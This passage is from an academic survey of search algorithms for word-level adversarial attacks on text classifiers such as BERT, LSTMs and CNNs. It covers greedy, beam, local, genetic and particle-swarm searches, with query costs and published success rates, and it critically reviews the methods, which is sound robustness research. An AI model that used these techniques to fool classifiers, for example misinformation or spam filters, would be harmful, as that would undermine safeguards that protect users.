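The figures for the random ranking probably understate its effect. On AG News, 30 edits can misspell most of the words in an average item, yet Gao and colleagues report that accuracy fell only from 90.5% to 89.3%. Losing that many words would probably lower accuracy by more than 1.2 points, so the table may overstate how much the other rankings add.

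To reduce the number of queries needed to rank words, *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) proposes two new ways of selecting the words to attack. It uses WordNet synonyms as replacements and evaluates both methods by average queries as well as success rate.

### Plain greedy search and beam search

In each round, plain greedy search tries every substitute for every word not yet changed and keeps the single change with the highest score, without ranking the words first. It stops when the label flips or no words are left to change. Because it compares all remaining positions again in every round, it can account for a word becoming more important because of an earlier change.

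Beam search keeps several partly changed texts at a time. With a beam of width b, it tries every further change to each of the b texts in each round, scores the results, and keeps the best b overall. Plain greedy search is beam search with a width of one.

Yoo and colleagues describe how the number of queries grows for a text of W words with T substitutes each. A round of greedy search takes up to W·T queries, and there may be W rounds, for a total of W²·T. A beam of width b multiplies that total by b. The table applies this to three substitutes per word and a beam of width eight. The third column gives the number of queries for a 20-word text when the label flips after three changes. The last two columns give the worst case, in which the search changes every word.

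| Method | Growth | 20 words, three changes | 20 words, worst case | 200 words, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy | W·T | 29 | 80 | 800 |
| Plain greedy | W²·T | 171 | 630 | 60,300 |
| Beam search | b·W²·T | 948 | 4,620 | 478,200 |

The differences are tolerable for a single sentence, where even the worst case involves testing far fewer than the 1.1 trillion texts in the search space. The two methods without a ranking require a lot of computation for a long review.

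Beam search entered this field through a white-box attack. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a model that reads characters, and used gradients to avoid most of the queries. The gradient of the model's error J with respect to each possible character gives an estimate of what any single change, or flip, would do. For changing character a to character b at some position, the estimate is

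change in error ≈ (∂J/∂b) − (∂J/∂a)

One forward and one backward pass through the model give these estimates for every flip at once. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 allows 200 × 69 = 13,800 flips, and exact scoring would need a forward pass for each. The beam search adds up the estimates along each sequence of flips, recomputing the gradient after every flip, and keeps the sequences with the highest totals. With a beam of width b, a search for r flips needs about b·r forward passes and as many backward passes. Exact scoring would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

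HotFlip tested beam search on AG News with a beam width of ten, changing at most 10% of the characters. It counted an attack as successful only if the model predicted the wrong class with confidence above a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, beam search still fooled the model on more than 90% of the items. Greedy search did less well, especially at high thresholds. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" turned a 57% "world" prediction into a 95% "science and technology" one.

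The same method rarely succeeded with whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the old and new words to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and they did not replace stop words. These constraints left so few adversarial texts to find that a better search would have helped little. With one or two changes per sentence, the method produced 41 adversarial examples, from 2% of the film-review sentences that the model had classified correctly.

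A wide beam can also lower the quality of the adversarial examples it finds. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) uses beam search to attack misinformation classifiers, with RoBERTa proposing the substitutes. It tests ranking the words with LIME, a general method for estimating how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. Wide beams covered more of the search space but introduced less coherent substitutes, and attacks on models trained on adversarial examples needed the more aggressive settings. The suggested remedy is a stricter part-of-speech rule, which would probably lower the success rate.

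### The searches on "a terrible film"

In the invented example from earlier, only "a dreadful movie" scores above the 0.50 needed to flip the label.

Plain greedy search chooses "awful" in the first round because 0.30 is the best score available. In the second round it can only change "film", which gives "an awful movie" a score of 0.42. It has then changed both words, so it stops without succeeding.

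A beam search of width two keeps "an awful film", at 0.30, and "a dreadful film", at 0.25, after the first round. In the second round it changes "film" in both and finds "a dreadful movie" at 0.61. By then it has queried all five possible changed texts, so in a space this small it saves no queries over exhaustive search.

The result of ranked greedy search depends on which word is ranked first. If "terrible" is first, the search replaces it with "awful" and ends at 0.42, as plain greedy search does. If "film" is first, the search replaces it with "movie" at 0.20, then compares "an awful movie" with "a dreadful movie" and succeeds. A sensible ranking would almost certainly put "terrible" first because that word expresses the opinion, so in this example the more accurate ranking makes the search fail.

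PWWS fails whichever word it replaces first. It picks the best substitute for each word using the original text, which gives "awful" and "movie". It doesn't revise those choices, so the only combination it can reach is "an awful movie".

### Local search

A search could also fix "an awful movie" by going back and replacing "awful" with "dreadful". *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presents a search built around such moves.

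They restate the attack as selecting a set. V is the set of all substitutes for all the words in the text, and the attacker picks a subset S, with at most one substitute per word, to maximize f(S), the score of the resulting text. For the three-word review, V is {awful, dreadful, movie}. The set {awful, movie} is allowed, but {awful, dreadful} is not, because both would replace the same word.

The general form of this problem, which allows a separate limit for each word, is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a time that grows polynomially with its size. A special case of a hard problem can be easy, so showing that text attacks are hard requires a separate proof. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) give one for some classifiers, even fairly simple ones, in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*. They show that a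 method that solved the attack quickly would also quickly solve subset sum, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total.

The local search starts from the unchanged text, and at every step it considers three kinds of move:

- **Insert:** change a word that still has its original form.
- **Delete:** put an original word back.
- **Exchange:** replace one chosen substitute with another.

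The method scores all the available moves and makes the best one, repeating until it reaches a local optimum, a text that no single move can improve. If insertions were the only moves, it would be plain greedy search.

On the three-word review, it begins like greedy search, replacing "terrible" with "awful" and then "film" with "movie", and reaches a score of 0.42. Restoring "terrible" would lower the score to 0.20, and restoring "film" would lower it to 0.30. Replacing "awful" with "dreadful" raises the score to 0.61 and flips the label.

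Liu and colleagues also bound the number of queries. If each exchange stays within one word, as in their illustration, a step tries each of the |V| substitutes about once, which takes on the order of |V| queries. If the search accepts only moves that raise the score by at least a small amount ε, it can take at most 1/ε steps, because the score is a probability and can't rise by more than 1 in total. The search therefore takes at most on the order of |V|/ε queries, or about 6,000 with 60 substitutes and ε = 0.01. An attack normally ends much sooner because it stops at the first label flip. However, a search that rejects gains smaller than ε may stop just short of a local optimum, and the guarantees on the quality of the result assume that it reaches one.

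### Submodularity, or diminishing returns

Searches that build up a set one item at a time do provably well on functions with diminishing returns. Such functions are called submodular. A function f is submodular if, whenever a set X lies inside a larger set Y and e is an item outside both,

f(X with e) − f(X) ≥ f(Y with e) − f(Y)

In an attack, this would mean that a substitute never helps more after other changes than before them. A search could then rule out weak substitutes at the start, because none of them would become decisive later. The "terrible film" table is a counterexample, since "movie" adds 0.10 in the original review but 0.36 once "dreadful" is in place.

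Lei and colleagues applied this idea to text attacks. Their set S contains positions in the text instead of substitutes, and f(S) is the highest probability of the wrong class that the attacker can reach by changing only the words at those positions. If f is submodular, choosing positions greedily achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value for a given number of changes.

The definition of f assumes the best combination of substitutes for the chosen positions. In the "terrible film" table, f for the two positions is 0.61, but a greedy search that has already chosen "awful" stops at 0.42. The 63% guarantee therefore holds for a search that revisits its earlier substitutes whenever it adds a position, which plain greedy search doesn't do.

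They proved submodularity for two simplified kinds of network. One is a word-level CNN without the final softmax layer. Its windows of words must not overlap, its final weights must not be negative, and the attacker may use only substitutes that increase the response of every filter. The other is a recurrent network, simpler than an LSTM, with a single hidden unit. The weight on that unit must be positive, and the activation function must rise at a decreasing rate. The LSTM they attacked in their experiments had 512 hidden units, so the proof doesn't cover it.

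Their practical method handles interactions between words more directly. It uses gradients to find the five most influential words, tries every combination of their substitutes, and keeps the best one before moving on. They compared it with two alternatives on a word-level CNN. All three methods used the same substitutes and could change at most 20% of the words.

| Search | Fake news | Spam email | Yelp |
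|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate only | 12.8% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Greedy, one word per round | 28.4% | 24.9% | 45.0% |
| Gradient-guided, five words per round | 45.4% | 45.3% | 55.9% |

The first of these treats the effects of the swaps as additive, and it did badly. The last took about a quarter of the time of the greedy search, but part of its advantage comes from the set-up. The victim model switched off a random 5% of its units at every query, and Lei and colleagues note that this noise can hide the small gain from one swap more easily than the larger gain from five.

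Real classifiers are rarely submodular in the strict sense. Liu and colleagues give a counterexample in which BERT classifies a film review, f is the probability of the label "negative", and two of the substitutes are "get" and "cinema".

| Substitutes in use | Probability of "negative" (× 10⁻⁵) | Gain from adding "get" (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.432 | |
| get | 2.724 | 0.292 |
| cinema | 2.664 | |
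| cinema and get | 3.141 | 0.477 |

"Get" raises the probability more after "cinema" than it does alone. The effect also appears in the ratios, so it doesn't seem to be just a result of the probabilities being so close to zero. "Get" multiplies the probability by 1.12 alone and by 1.18 after "cinema".

The example is not unusual. Liu and colleagues drew 100 texts from each of three datasets, with a different victim model for each dataset, and found that the score was submodular for only one of the 300 texts. Yoo and colleagues had suggested that attacks on BERT-like models might be approximately submodular. The two findings are compatible because a single pair of substitutes that violates submodularity is enough to fail the strict test, but a greedy search can still do well if most pairs satisfy the condition.

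### What the guarantees promise

For a submodular score, Liu and colleagues prove that any local optimum S satisfies

2 f(S) + f(V∖S) ≥ f(C)

where C is the best possible selection and V∖S contains all the substitutes that S leaves out. Two guarantees follow from this. The left-hand side consists of f(S) twice and f(V∖S) once, so at least one of the two values must reach a third of the optimum. The algorithm compares S with V∖S at the end and returns the better one, which secures one third.

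The second guarantee applies when some word has more than two substitutes. S uses at most one of them, so V∖S contains at least two for the same word and is not a legal text. Illegal sets score zero in the proof, so 2 f(S) ≥ f(C), which means S scores at least half the optimum.

Scoring illegal texts as zero violates submodularity, however. Suppose a word has the substitutes a, b and c. Adding c to {a} makes a legal text illegal, so the score falls from a positive value to zero. Adding c to {a, b}, which is already illegal, leaves the score at zero. Submodularity requires the gain from adding c to be at least as large for the smaller set, but here it is smaller. If we take the definitions literally, the two conditions for the one-half guarantee never hold together for a model that gives every class some probability.

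Even where it holds, the guarantee does not ensure a successful attack, because it only sets a minimum for the score, and the attack succeeds only if the score crosses the classifier's decision threshold. Suppose the best text in the search space scores 0.9 against a two-class model, where the threshold is 0.50. The guaranteed score is half of that, 0.45, which is too low to change the label. Even an optimum of 1.0 would guarantee only 0.50, which is the threshold itself.

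Liu and colleagues also give a version of the guarantee for scores that are not submodular. It adds a correction to the right-hand side, based on how far the score departs from diminishing returns, and the correction grows with the number of substitutes involved. They calculated a guaranteed score of close to 0.5 for one SST-2 sentence that was short enough for them to try every changed text. The local search did much better, ending near the true optimum, which is encouraging but is evidence from only one sentence.

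### Local search against the other methods

The stronger case for local search comes from experiments. Liu and colleagues replaced the search method in five published attacks and kept each attack's substitutes and constraints. They tested 26 victim models on eight datasets covering five tasks (sentiment, news topics, textual entailment, question answering and translation). They attacked every correctly classified test text of 10 to 100 words and counted an attack as a failure if it changed more than 25% of the words.

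The table shows some of their results, with each success rate followed by the average number of queries. The Morpheus attack works through the text in order, changing only the endings of words. Against a question-answering model, it succeeds only if the answer's score drops to zero.

| Original attack | Victim model and dataset | With its own search | With local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (ranked greedy) | BERT, MR | 78.6%, 128 | 92.9%, 614 |
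| TextFooler (ranked greedy) | BERT, SNLI | 88.9%, 69 | 95.9%, 279 |
| PWWS (ranked greedy) | Word-level CNN, IMDB | 82.8%, 153 | 85.6%, 599 |
| PWWS (ranked greedy) | Character-level CNN, AG News | 74.3%, 75 | 82.6%, 165 |
| Morpheus (greedy in text order) | BERT, SQuAD questions | 18.3%, 32 | 25.0%, 49 |
| Genetic algorithm | LSTM, IMDB | 94.6%, 2,257 | 99.3%, 665 |
| Genetic algorithm | Neural network, SNLI | 33.8%, 2,989 | 42.8%, 128 |
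| Particle swarm | BERT, IMDB | 94.8%, 5,375 | 94.2%, 4,332 |
| Particle swarm | BERT, SST-2 | 89.4%, 1,642 | 89.6%, 344 |
| Particle swarm | BERT, SNLI | 76.4%, 2,151 | 76.4%, 233 |

Local search had the higher success rate in 25 of the 26 cases. The exception was BERT on IMDB, where it was compared with the particle swarm. Its success rate was 2.8 to 14.4 percentage points higher than those of the three greedy attacks, but it needed 1.5 to 5.6 times as many queries. An attacker with a budget of 150 queries per text would have to stay with TextFooler's own search.

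Local search mainly saves queries compared with population searches, which keep many candidate texts at once. Liu and colleagues describe the saving as an order of magnitude in six of eight cases, which is generous. In their figures, queries fell by a factor of nine or more in three cases, all on the short SNLI sentences, and by a factor of three to five in another three. In the remaining two, where the attack used the long HowNet substitute lists on IMDB reviews, the factors were only 1.2 and 1.6. Local search tries every substitute at each step, so it loses most of its advantage on long texts with long lists.

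Local search also tended to change fewer words. On IMDB it changed 5.0% of the words, compared with 8.0% for the genetic algorithm. In attacks on BERT using MR, it changed 8.6%, compared with 10.0% for TextFooler's search.

The deletions and exchanges that set local search apart account for little of this reduction in queries. In the six particle-swarm cases, Liu and colleagues also ran plain greedy search, which only inserts. Its success rate was 0.1 to 3 points lower than local search's, and it used 5% to 30% fewer queries. Against BERT on SNLI, plain greedy search succeeded on 75.8% of the texts with 174 queries each, while the particle swarm needed 2,151 queries to reach 76.4%. Traps like the one in "a terrible film" occur, but they seldom decided whether an attack succeeded in these experiments. Most of the reduction in queries came from checking every single-word change and taking the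 best.

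## Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm keeps many changed texts at once and makes new ones by combining pairs of them. Its vocabulary comes from natural selection. The current texts are the population, and each round that replaces them is a generation. A text's fitness is the score that determines how likely it is to become a parent. Crossover mixes two parents into a child, and mutation makes a further change to the child.

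Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm in their 2018 attack because it needs only the classifier's output scores, not its gradients. They also expected a population of texts to find adversarial examples with fewer changed words than a search that follows a single text.

### The Perturb step

Every new substitution comes from one routine, which Alzantot and colleagues call Perturb. It changes a single word:

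1. Choose a word at random, leaving out common articles and prepositions. The chance of choosing a word is proportional to its number of neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in the counter-fitted embedding.
2. Take the word's eight nearest neighbours within that distance, and keep the four that fit the context best according to a language model.
3. Query the victim model with each of these four versions of the text, and keep the one with the highest probability for the target class.

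The algorithm therefore picks the word at random and its substitute greedily. Because of the weighting in step 1, a word with eight neighbours is four times as likely to change as a word with two, whether or not either word affects the model's prediction.

As Alzantot and colleagues describe it, Perturb makes the best available swap even if it lowers the target probability. The version in TextAttack accepts a swap only if it raises the score, and otherwise tries another word.

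### From one generation to the next

The attack starts by running Perturb 60 times on the original text, which gives 60 texts with one changed word each. It then repeats four steps for up to 20 generations:

1. Measure each text's fitness, which is the model's probability for the target class.
2. If the fittest text gets the target label, stop and return it.
3. Otherwise copy the fittest text unchanged into the next generation.
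4. Fill the other 59 places with children. For each child, draw two parents, take every word from one parent or the other with equal probability, and run Perturb on the result.

Because the best text always survives, the highest fitness never falls. With two classes, fitness equals the score 1 − p(y | x′) that the greedy searches use.

Fitter texts become parents more often:

chance of drawing x′ = fitness(x′) ÷ (sum of fitness over the population)

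If the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to fitness, a text with a fitness of 0.30 is 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.20. TextAttack instead uses a softmax with a temperature of 0.3, which makes the chance proportional to e^(fitness ÷ 0.3). For these two texts the ratio is similar, at 1.4. The rules differ much more against a confident model, where most fitness values are tiny. A text at 0.01 is ten times as likely to be chosen as one at 0.001 under the first rule, but only 1.03 times as likely under the softmax, which therefore picks early parents almost at random.

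Uniform crossover takes each word from either parent with equal chance, so on average it neither adds nor removes changes. If each parent has five changed words in different places, the child inherits five on average, and Perturb then adds a sixth. The number of changes therefore grows by roughly one per generation. For a 100-word review, 20 generations produce about 20 changes, the most that the attack's 20% limit permits. On SNLI, the limit typically allows only two changes, so most children exceed it after a generation or two.

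The fitness score does not penalize extra changes. Alzantot and colleagues count an attack as failed if its text exceeds the limit on changes, whereas some later genetic attacks make minimizing the number of changes a second objective.

Crossover can also break the other constraints. A substitute that passed the language model's check beside one word may end up beside a different word in the child, and the original attack doesn't check again. Yoo and colleagues added a check to their version, which retries a failed crossover up to 20 times and uses one of the parents as the child if every retry fails. TextAttack's copy of the 2018 attack leaves this check off, so it can produce some texts that its stated constraints would exclude.

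### The search on "a terrible film"

Suppose the population for the invented three-word review includes "a dreadful film", which scores 0.25, and "a terrible movie", which scores 0.20. Crossover between them can produce four equally likely results.

| First word from | Second word from | Child | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dreadful film | a dreadful film | a dreadful film | 0.25 |
| a dreadful film | a terrible movie | a dreadful movie | 0.61 |
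| a terrible movie | a dreadful film | a terrible film | 0.10 |
| a terrible movie | a terrible movie | a terrible movie | 0.20 |

One in four children changes the classifier's label. Plain greedy search misses that child because it discards both parents in its first round, when "an awful film" scores 0.30.

The algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues would reach the same answer differently. Perturb keeps only the best substitute for the word it picks, so on the original review it always changes "terrible" to "awful", never "dreadful". The first population would contain about 40 copies of "an awful film" and 20 of "a terrible movie", because "terrible" has two substitutes and "film" has one.

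When Perturb picks "terrible" in a copy of "a terrible movie", it compares "an awful movie" at 0.42 with "a dreadful movie" at 0.61 and finds a text that flips the label. With selection in proportion to fitness, about 16% of children are "a terrible movie" after crossover. If Perturb picks only unchanged words, about nine of the 59 children in the next generation would succeed. The search works here because the population kept a weak text that a greedy search would have dropped. Crossover isn't essential, since running Perturb directly on "a terrible movie" would have the same effect.

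### How many queries the settings imply

Only the last step of Perturb queries the victim model, up to four times per call. The first population therefore costs 60 × 4 = 240 queries. Each later generation costs 59 × 4 = 236, provided that the attack reuses the probabilities Perturb has already obtained. The maximum is

240 + 20 × 236 = 4,960 queries per text

According to Yoo and colleagues, the number of queries grows with the number of generations times the population size times the number of substitutes, or 20 × 60 × 4 = 4,800 with these settings. The formula doesn't include text length, so a failed attack on a short sentence can take as many queries as a failed attack on a long review, which isn't true of ranked greedy search.

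Successful attacks stop sooner. In *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) ran the genetic attack as a baseline with a limit of 6,000 queries. It used an average of 1,427.5 queries on IMDB and 971.9 on SNLI, which would be about five and three generations, respectively, at 236 queries per generation. Yoo and colleagues couldn't replicate the paper's results, so these figures are only a rough check.

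In their own tests on BERT, the average number of queries per successful attack ranged from 78 on SNLI with embedding neighbours to 11,015 on Yelp with HowNet substitutes. Both extremes are consistent with the formula, because strict similarity thresholds left few embedding neighbours to test, while the HowNet lists are long and the version they tested had no language model to cut them to four.

### What the first experiments compared

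Alzantot and colleagues attacked 1,000 IMDB reviews and 500 SNLI pairs that their models had classified correctly. The IMDB model was an LSTM with 90% accuracy. The SNLI model had 83% accuracy and summed the word vectors of each sentence, so it ignored word order. Their baseline applied Perturb repeatedly to a single text.

| Search | IMDB success | IMDB words changed | SNLI success | SNLI words changed |
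|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 97% | 14.7% | 70% | 23% |
| Repeated Perturb | 52% | 19% | not run | not run |

A successful attack took 43.5 seconds on average on IMDB and 5 seconds on SNLI.

Alzantot and colleagues credit the 45-point gap on IMDB to the population, but the baseline is weak in two ways. It picks words at random, so it uses many of its 20 permitted changes on words that hardly affect the model. It also makes far fewer queries than the genetic search, since 20 changes with four candidates each take only 80. Running the baseline 60 times with fresh random choices, a test they don't report, would take 4,800 queries, about the same as the genetic search, and would surely succeed on more than 52% of the reviews.

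Ranked greedy search is a stronger baseline because it changes the influential words first. The experiments of Yoo and colleagues, which hold the substitutes and constraints fixed, show how much this can matter. Against BERT on Yelp with HowNet substitutes, greedy search in random order succeeded on 72.3% of reviews and the genetic algorithm on 89.3%. Greedy search with TextFooler's deletion ranking reached 91.9%, with 364 queries per success instead of 11,015. With embedding neighbours the three rates were 29.9%, 37.6% and 33.7%, so there the genetic algorithm kept about half of its lead over the random order. (It generally did worse than beam search, at a higher cost.)

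Alzantot and colleagues say they left the baseline out for SNLI because it never succeeded within the 25% limit. One of their examples makes this hard to believe. Replacing "runner" with "racer" in "A runner wants to head for the finish line" changed the model's answer from entailment to contradiction. Repeated Perturb would find that swap whenever it happened to pick "runner" first.

### Changing the same word more than once

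A search that changes each position only once can get stuck at "an awful movie", as greedy search does. Wang, Jin and He (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Word Level*, proposed an Improved Genetic Algorithm that can revise earlier choices. It differs from the 2018 version in three ways:

- **First population:** it contains one text for each word of the input, with that word replaced. Every position gets a try, whereas random picks tend to repeat the words with many neighbours.
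- **Crossover:** the algorithm cuts both parents at the same random point and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. In a 20-word text, the cut separates two neighbouring words only one time in 20, compared with half the time under uniform crossover. Swaps that work together as a pair are therefore more likely to stay together.
- **Mutation:** it may replace a word that has already changed, or restore the original, up to a fixed number of times per position. TextAttack's default is five.

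The third change lets the search turn "an awful movie" into "a dreadful movie", which is the exchange move of local search.

Wang and colleagues compared this algorithm with the 2018 version, with PWWS and with an earlier greedy attack that doesn't rank the words. They used 200 texts for each model. The table shows success rates calculated from their after-attack accuracies.

| Victim model and dataset | Unranked greedy | PWWS | 2018 genetic | Improved genetic |
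|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level CNN, IMDB | 85.0% | 95.0% | 92.0% | 99.0% |
| LSTM, IMDB | 90.5% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| Word-level CNN, AG News | 64.0% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| LSTM, AG News | 50.0% | 45.5% | 52.3% | 56.4% |
| Word-level CNN, Yahoo questions | 71.3% | 84.9% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| LSTM, Yahoo questions | 61.5% | 70.5% | 77.9% | 85.3% |

(The paper also covers a bidirectional LSTM. All of its AG News figures are identical to those for the CNN, which looks like a copying error.)

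The improved algorithm did best in every row, although its lead over the 2018 version on AG News is only six to eight texts. PWWS and the 2018 algorithm each beat the other in three rows, which is further evidence that using a population has no clear advantage over a ranked greedy search. The improved algorithm also changed fewer words in most cases. Against the LSTM on IMDB, for example, it changed 5.3% of the words, while the 2018 version changed 10.0%.

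Some of the gain probably comes from looser constraints. Wang and colleagues mention the language-model filter when they describe the 2018 mutation step, but not when they describe their own. Repeated replacement also loosens the distance limit, because each new word only has to be close to the current word, not to the original. If each replacement can move a word by 0.5, five replacements can move it up to 2.5 from the original. Wang and colleagues cap the number of replacements to keep the final word a synonym, but the cap only limits how far the word can drift and doesn't guarantee that it stays a synonym.

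One of their examples is a positive review that calls a film "a warm and enjoyable experience". The improved algorithm got the model to label it negative with two word swaps, while the 2018 version used five. One of the two replaced "warm" with "lukewarm", which noticeably weakens the praise.

### Fixing the substitutes in advance

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, did not let the attack replace the same word more than once. They say that the 2018 attack can change a word many times, so that its meaning drifts. Wang and colleagues, however, describe the 2018 attack as picking only words that it has not yet changed, and TextAttack implements it that way.

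One of their measurements shows how far such drift could go. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, they grouped together all the words connected by chains of embedding neighbours. A single group contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A search could therefore replace "good" with "terrible" through a series of small swaps, each within its distance limit.

In their version, the attack draws up the list of substitutes for every position before the search begins, using the original text. A neighbour z gets onto the list if

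log P(passage with z) ≥ log P(original passage) − 5

where P is the probability that a language model assigns to the word and up to six words on either side. This is a lenient test, since with natural logarithms it accepts a passage about 150 times less probable than the original. But it takes in more context than the 2018 filter, which used a slower language model and could consider only one word on either side.

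With the lists fixed, the attack no longer has to run the language model in every generation. Another advantage is that the search space has a definite size, because one swap doesn't affect which others are allowed. For IMDB reviews, the median search space contained 10^31 possible changed texts, and the largest contained 10^271.

Jia and colleagues ran the attack for 40 generations with a population of 60. It cut the IMDB accuracy of a normally trained CNN from 89% to 7.9%, a success rate of about 91%. On SNLI, it cut the accuracy of a model similar to the one Alzantot and colleagues attacked from 83% to 40.5%, a success rate of about 51%. The original attack had reached 70% with half as many generations, and it could change at most 25% of the words, a limit this version does not have. The models and goals differ somewhat, but the lower rate suggests that the fixed lists removed many of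 the substitutes that the 2018 attack had relied on.

Their work also provides a rare check on how often a genetic search misses a successful attack. They trained a CNN and proved that, for 74.2% of test reviews, no allowed combination of word swaps would change the label. The genetic attack reduced the model's accuracy to 75.0%, so it missed a possible flip on at most 0.8% of the reviews. However, the successful attacks on this model needed only a couple of changed words, so the result doesn't show that the search is equally thorough when a flip requires many. Running the attack on 1,000 reviews took more than three hours.

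### GAversary

Singh and colleagues published GAversary in June 2026. It stores each member of the population as a list of replacements and their positions, instead of a full text. It creates each member by mutating the original text five times. Each mutation masks a random word, finds the substitutes that best fit the context, and tests them on the victim model. If a mutation picks a position that was already changed, it updates the replacement there. Crossover copies each parent's replacements with a probability of 50%.

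The table compares GAversary with BAE and A2T, a 2021 attack that uses gradients to rank words. Each cell gives the success rate, converted from the published accuracies, followed by the share of words changed.

| Victim model and dataset | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level CNN, MR | 64.1%, 12.9% | 42.4%, 13.7% | 92.4%, 21.4% |
| LSTM, MR | 68.0%, 11.8% | 50.5%, 11.4% | 91.0%, 20.4% |
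| BERT, MR | 56.7%, 13.7% | 29.1%, 12.0% | 76.8%, 20.7% |
| Word-level CNN, AG News | 19.3%, 6.7% | 10.2%, 8.5% | 37.9%, 13.1% |
| LSTM, AG News | 19.8%, 6.7% | 15.4%, 7.6% | 32.2%, 12.7% |
| BERT, AG News | 14.3%, 7.3% | 12.9%, 7.7% | 23.1%, 12.3% |

Its best result was against the CNN on MR, where it cut accuracy from 76.83% to 5.82%, compared with 27.58% for BAE. Against BERT on AG News, it cut accuracy only from 95.14% to 73.17%, so more than three-quarters of the attacks failed.

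The comparison can't show that the genetic search caused the improvement, because GAversary also lacks BAE's similarity filter and changed nearly twice as many words. Some of its swaps are plainly wrong. It turned "over the screen" into "over per screen", even though its mutation step is supposed to skip words like "the", and it replaced "Melbourne" with other Australian cities.

Both baselines were also five or six years old at publication, and Singh and colleagues left out the stronger TextFooler. In 2019 experiments by Jin and colleagues, TextFooler cut a CNN's accuracy on MR from 78.0% to 2.8%, a success rate of 96.4%, and changed 14.3% of the words. Against BERT on AG News, it succeeded on 86.7% of the texts, compared with 23.1% for GAversary, though it changed 22.0% of the words. TextFooler's texts were less similar to the originals by the sentence encoder's measure, scoring 0.68 and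 0.57 in these two tests, compared with GAversary's 0.83 and 0.88.

It is also unclear which settings produced the results. Singh and colleagues describe a population of 60 and a limit of 20 generations in their text, but their table of settings lists a population of 20 and a limit of 30 generations. Neither set of values fits the reported number of queries. A failed attack runs through every generation, so even the table's settings require at least 20 × 30 = 600 queries, at one query per member in each generation. Since 77% of the attacks on BERT with AG News failed, the average should be above 460, yet the paper reports 218. That average may leave out failed attacks or repeated texts.

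The share of words changed suggests that evolution contributed little to the successes. The starting mutations can replace at most five words, which is 25% of a 20-word MR sentence and 12% of a 43-word AG News item. On average, GAversary changed about 21% of the words in MR and 12 to 13% in AG News. Many generations of crossover and mutation would probably have changed well over five words, so many of the successful texts may have come from the first population or soon after it.

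## Particle swarm optimisation

In *Open the Boxes of Words*, Zang, Yang and colleagues (2019) initially paired sememe substitutes with a genetic algorithm. They replaced it with particle swarm optimisation when they revised the paper. The revised attack is the one in the tables above.

James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart introduced particle swarm optimisation in 1995, modelling it on a flock of birds looking for food. The ordinary algorithm looks for the best point in a continuous space by moving many points, called particles, through it at once. Each particle has a position and a velocity. The algorithm also stores the best position each particle has visited and the best position any of them has visited. In every iteration it updates each coordinate of each particle:

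velocity = ω × velocity + c₁r₁ × (own best − position) + c₂r₂ × (swarm's best − position)

position = position + velocity

The inertia weight ω sets how much of the old velocity carries over, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a particle is at position 2 with a velocity of 1, its own best position is 4, and the swarm's best position is 10. With ω = 0.5, both constants at 1 and both random numbers at 0.5, the new velocity is 0.5 + 1 + 4 = 5.5, and the particle moves to 7.5.

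### From numbers to words

Particle swarm optimisation normally updates a particle's velocity by subtracting one position from another, but subtraction is not defined for words such as "terrible" and "awful". In the version by Zang and colleagues, a particle is a whole sentence, and each dimension is one word position. The velocity at each position determines the probability that the particle copies the word there from one of the stored best texts, rather than the distance the particle moves.

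The search uses 60 particles and up to 20 iterations, the same numbers as the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. Every particle starts as the original text with one word replaced, and its velocities start at random values between −1 and 1. The velocity update for each word is

v = ω × v + (1 − ω) × [I(own best's word, current word) + I(swarm's best's word, current word)]

and the probability of copying is the sigmoid of the result, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−v)), which turns any number into a probability.

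In the printed formula, I is +1 when the two words match and −1 when they differ. This looks like a mistake. If ω is 0.5, the old velocity is 0, and the current word differs from both best texts, the new velocity is −1 and the probability of copying is only 27%. For a word that already matches both, the probability is 73%, although copying it changes nothing. The reimplementation in TextAttack reverses the sign, so a word that differs is more likely to change. It also uses ±3 instead of ±1, which raises the probability for the differing word in this example to 95%.

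The inertia weight falls as the search goes on. With T as the maximum number of iterations and t as the current one, counting from zero,

ω = 0.2 + 0.6 × (T − t) ÷ T

ω starts at 0.8, so the random initial velocities dominate and the particles spread out. Near the end it is close to 0.2, and the velocities depend mainly on the comparison with the best texts.

Each particle then moves in two steps. It first moves towards its own best text with probability P₁, and then towards the swarm's best with probability P₂:

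P₁ = 0.8 − 0.6 × t ÷ T

P₂ = 0.2 + 0.6 × t ÷ T

If a particle moves, it copies each word with a probability set by its velocity; otherwise, its whole text stays the same for that step. Early on, the particles mostly explore around their own best texts, and later they gather around the swarm's best text.

Copying can only rearrange substitutes that some stored text already contains, or restore an original word. New substitutes come from mutation, which follows the move with probability

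P(mutation) = max(0, 1 − 2 × share of words changed)

A 20-word sentence with one changed word has a 90% chance of mutating, and one with five changed words has a 50% chance. The chance falls to zero only when half the words have changed, so this rule slows the growth in changes but doesn't keep a text under the attack's 25% limit.

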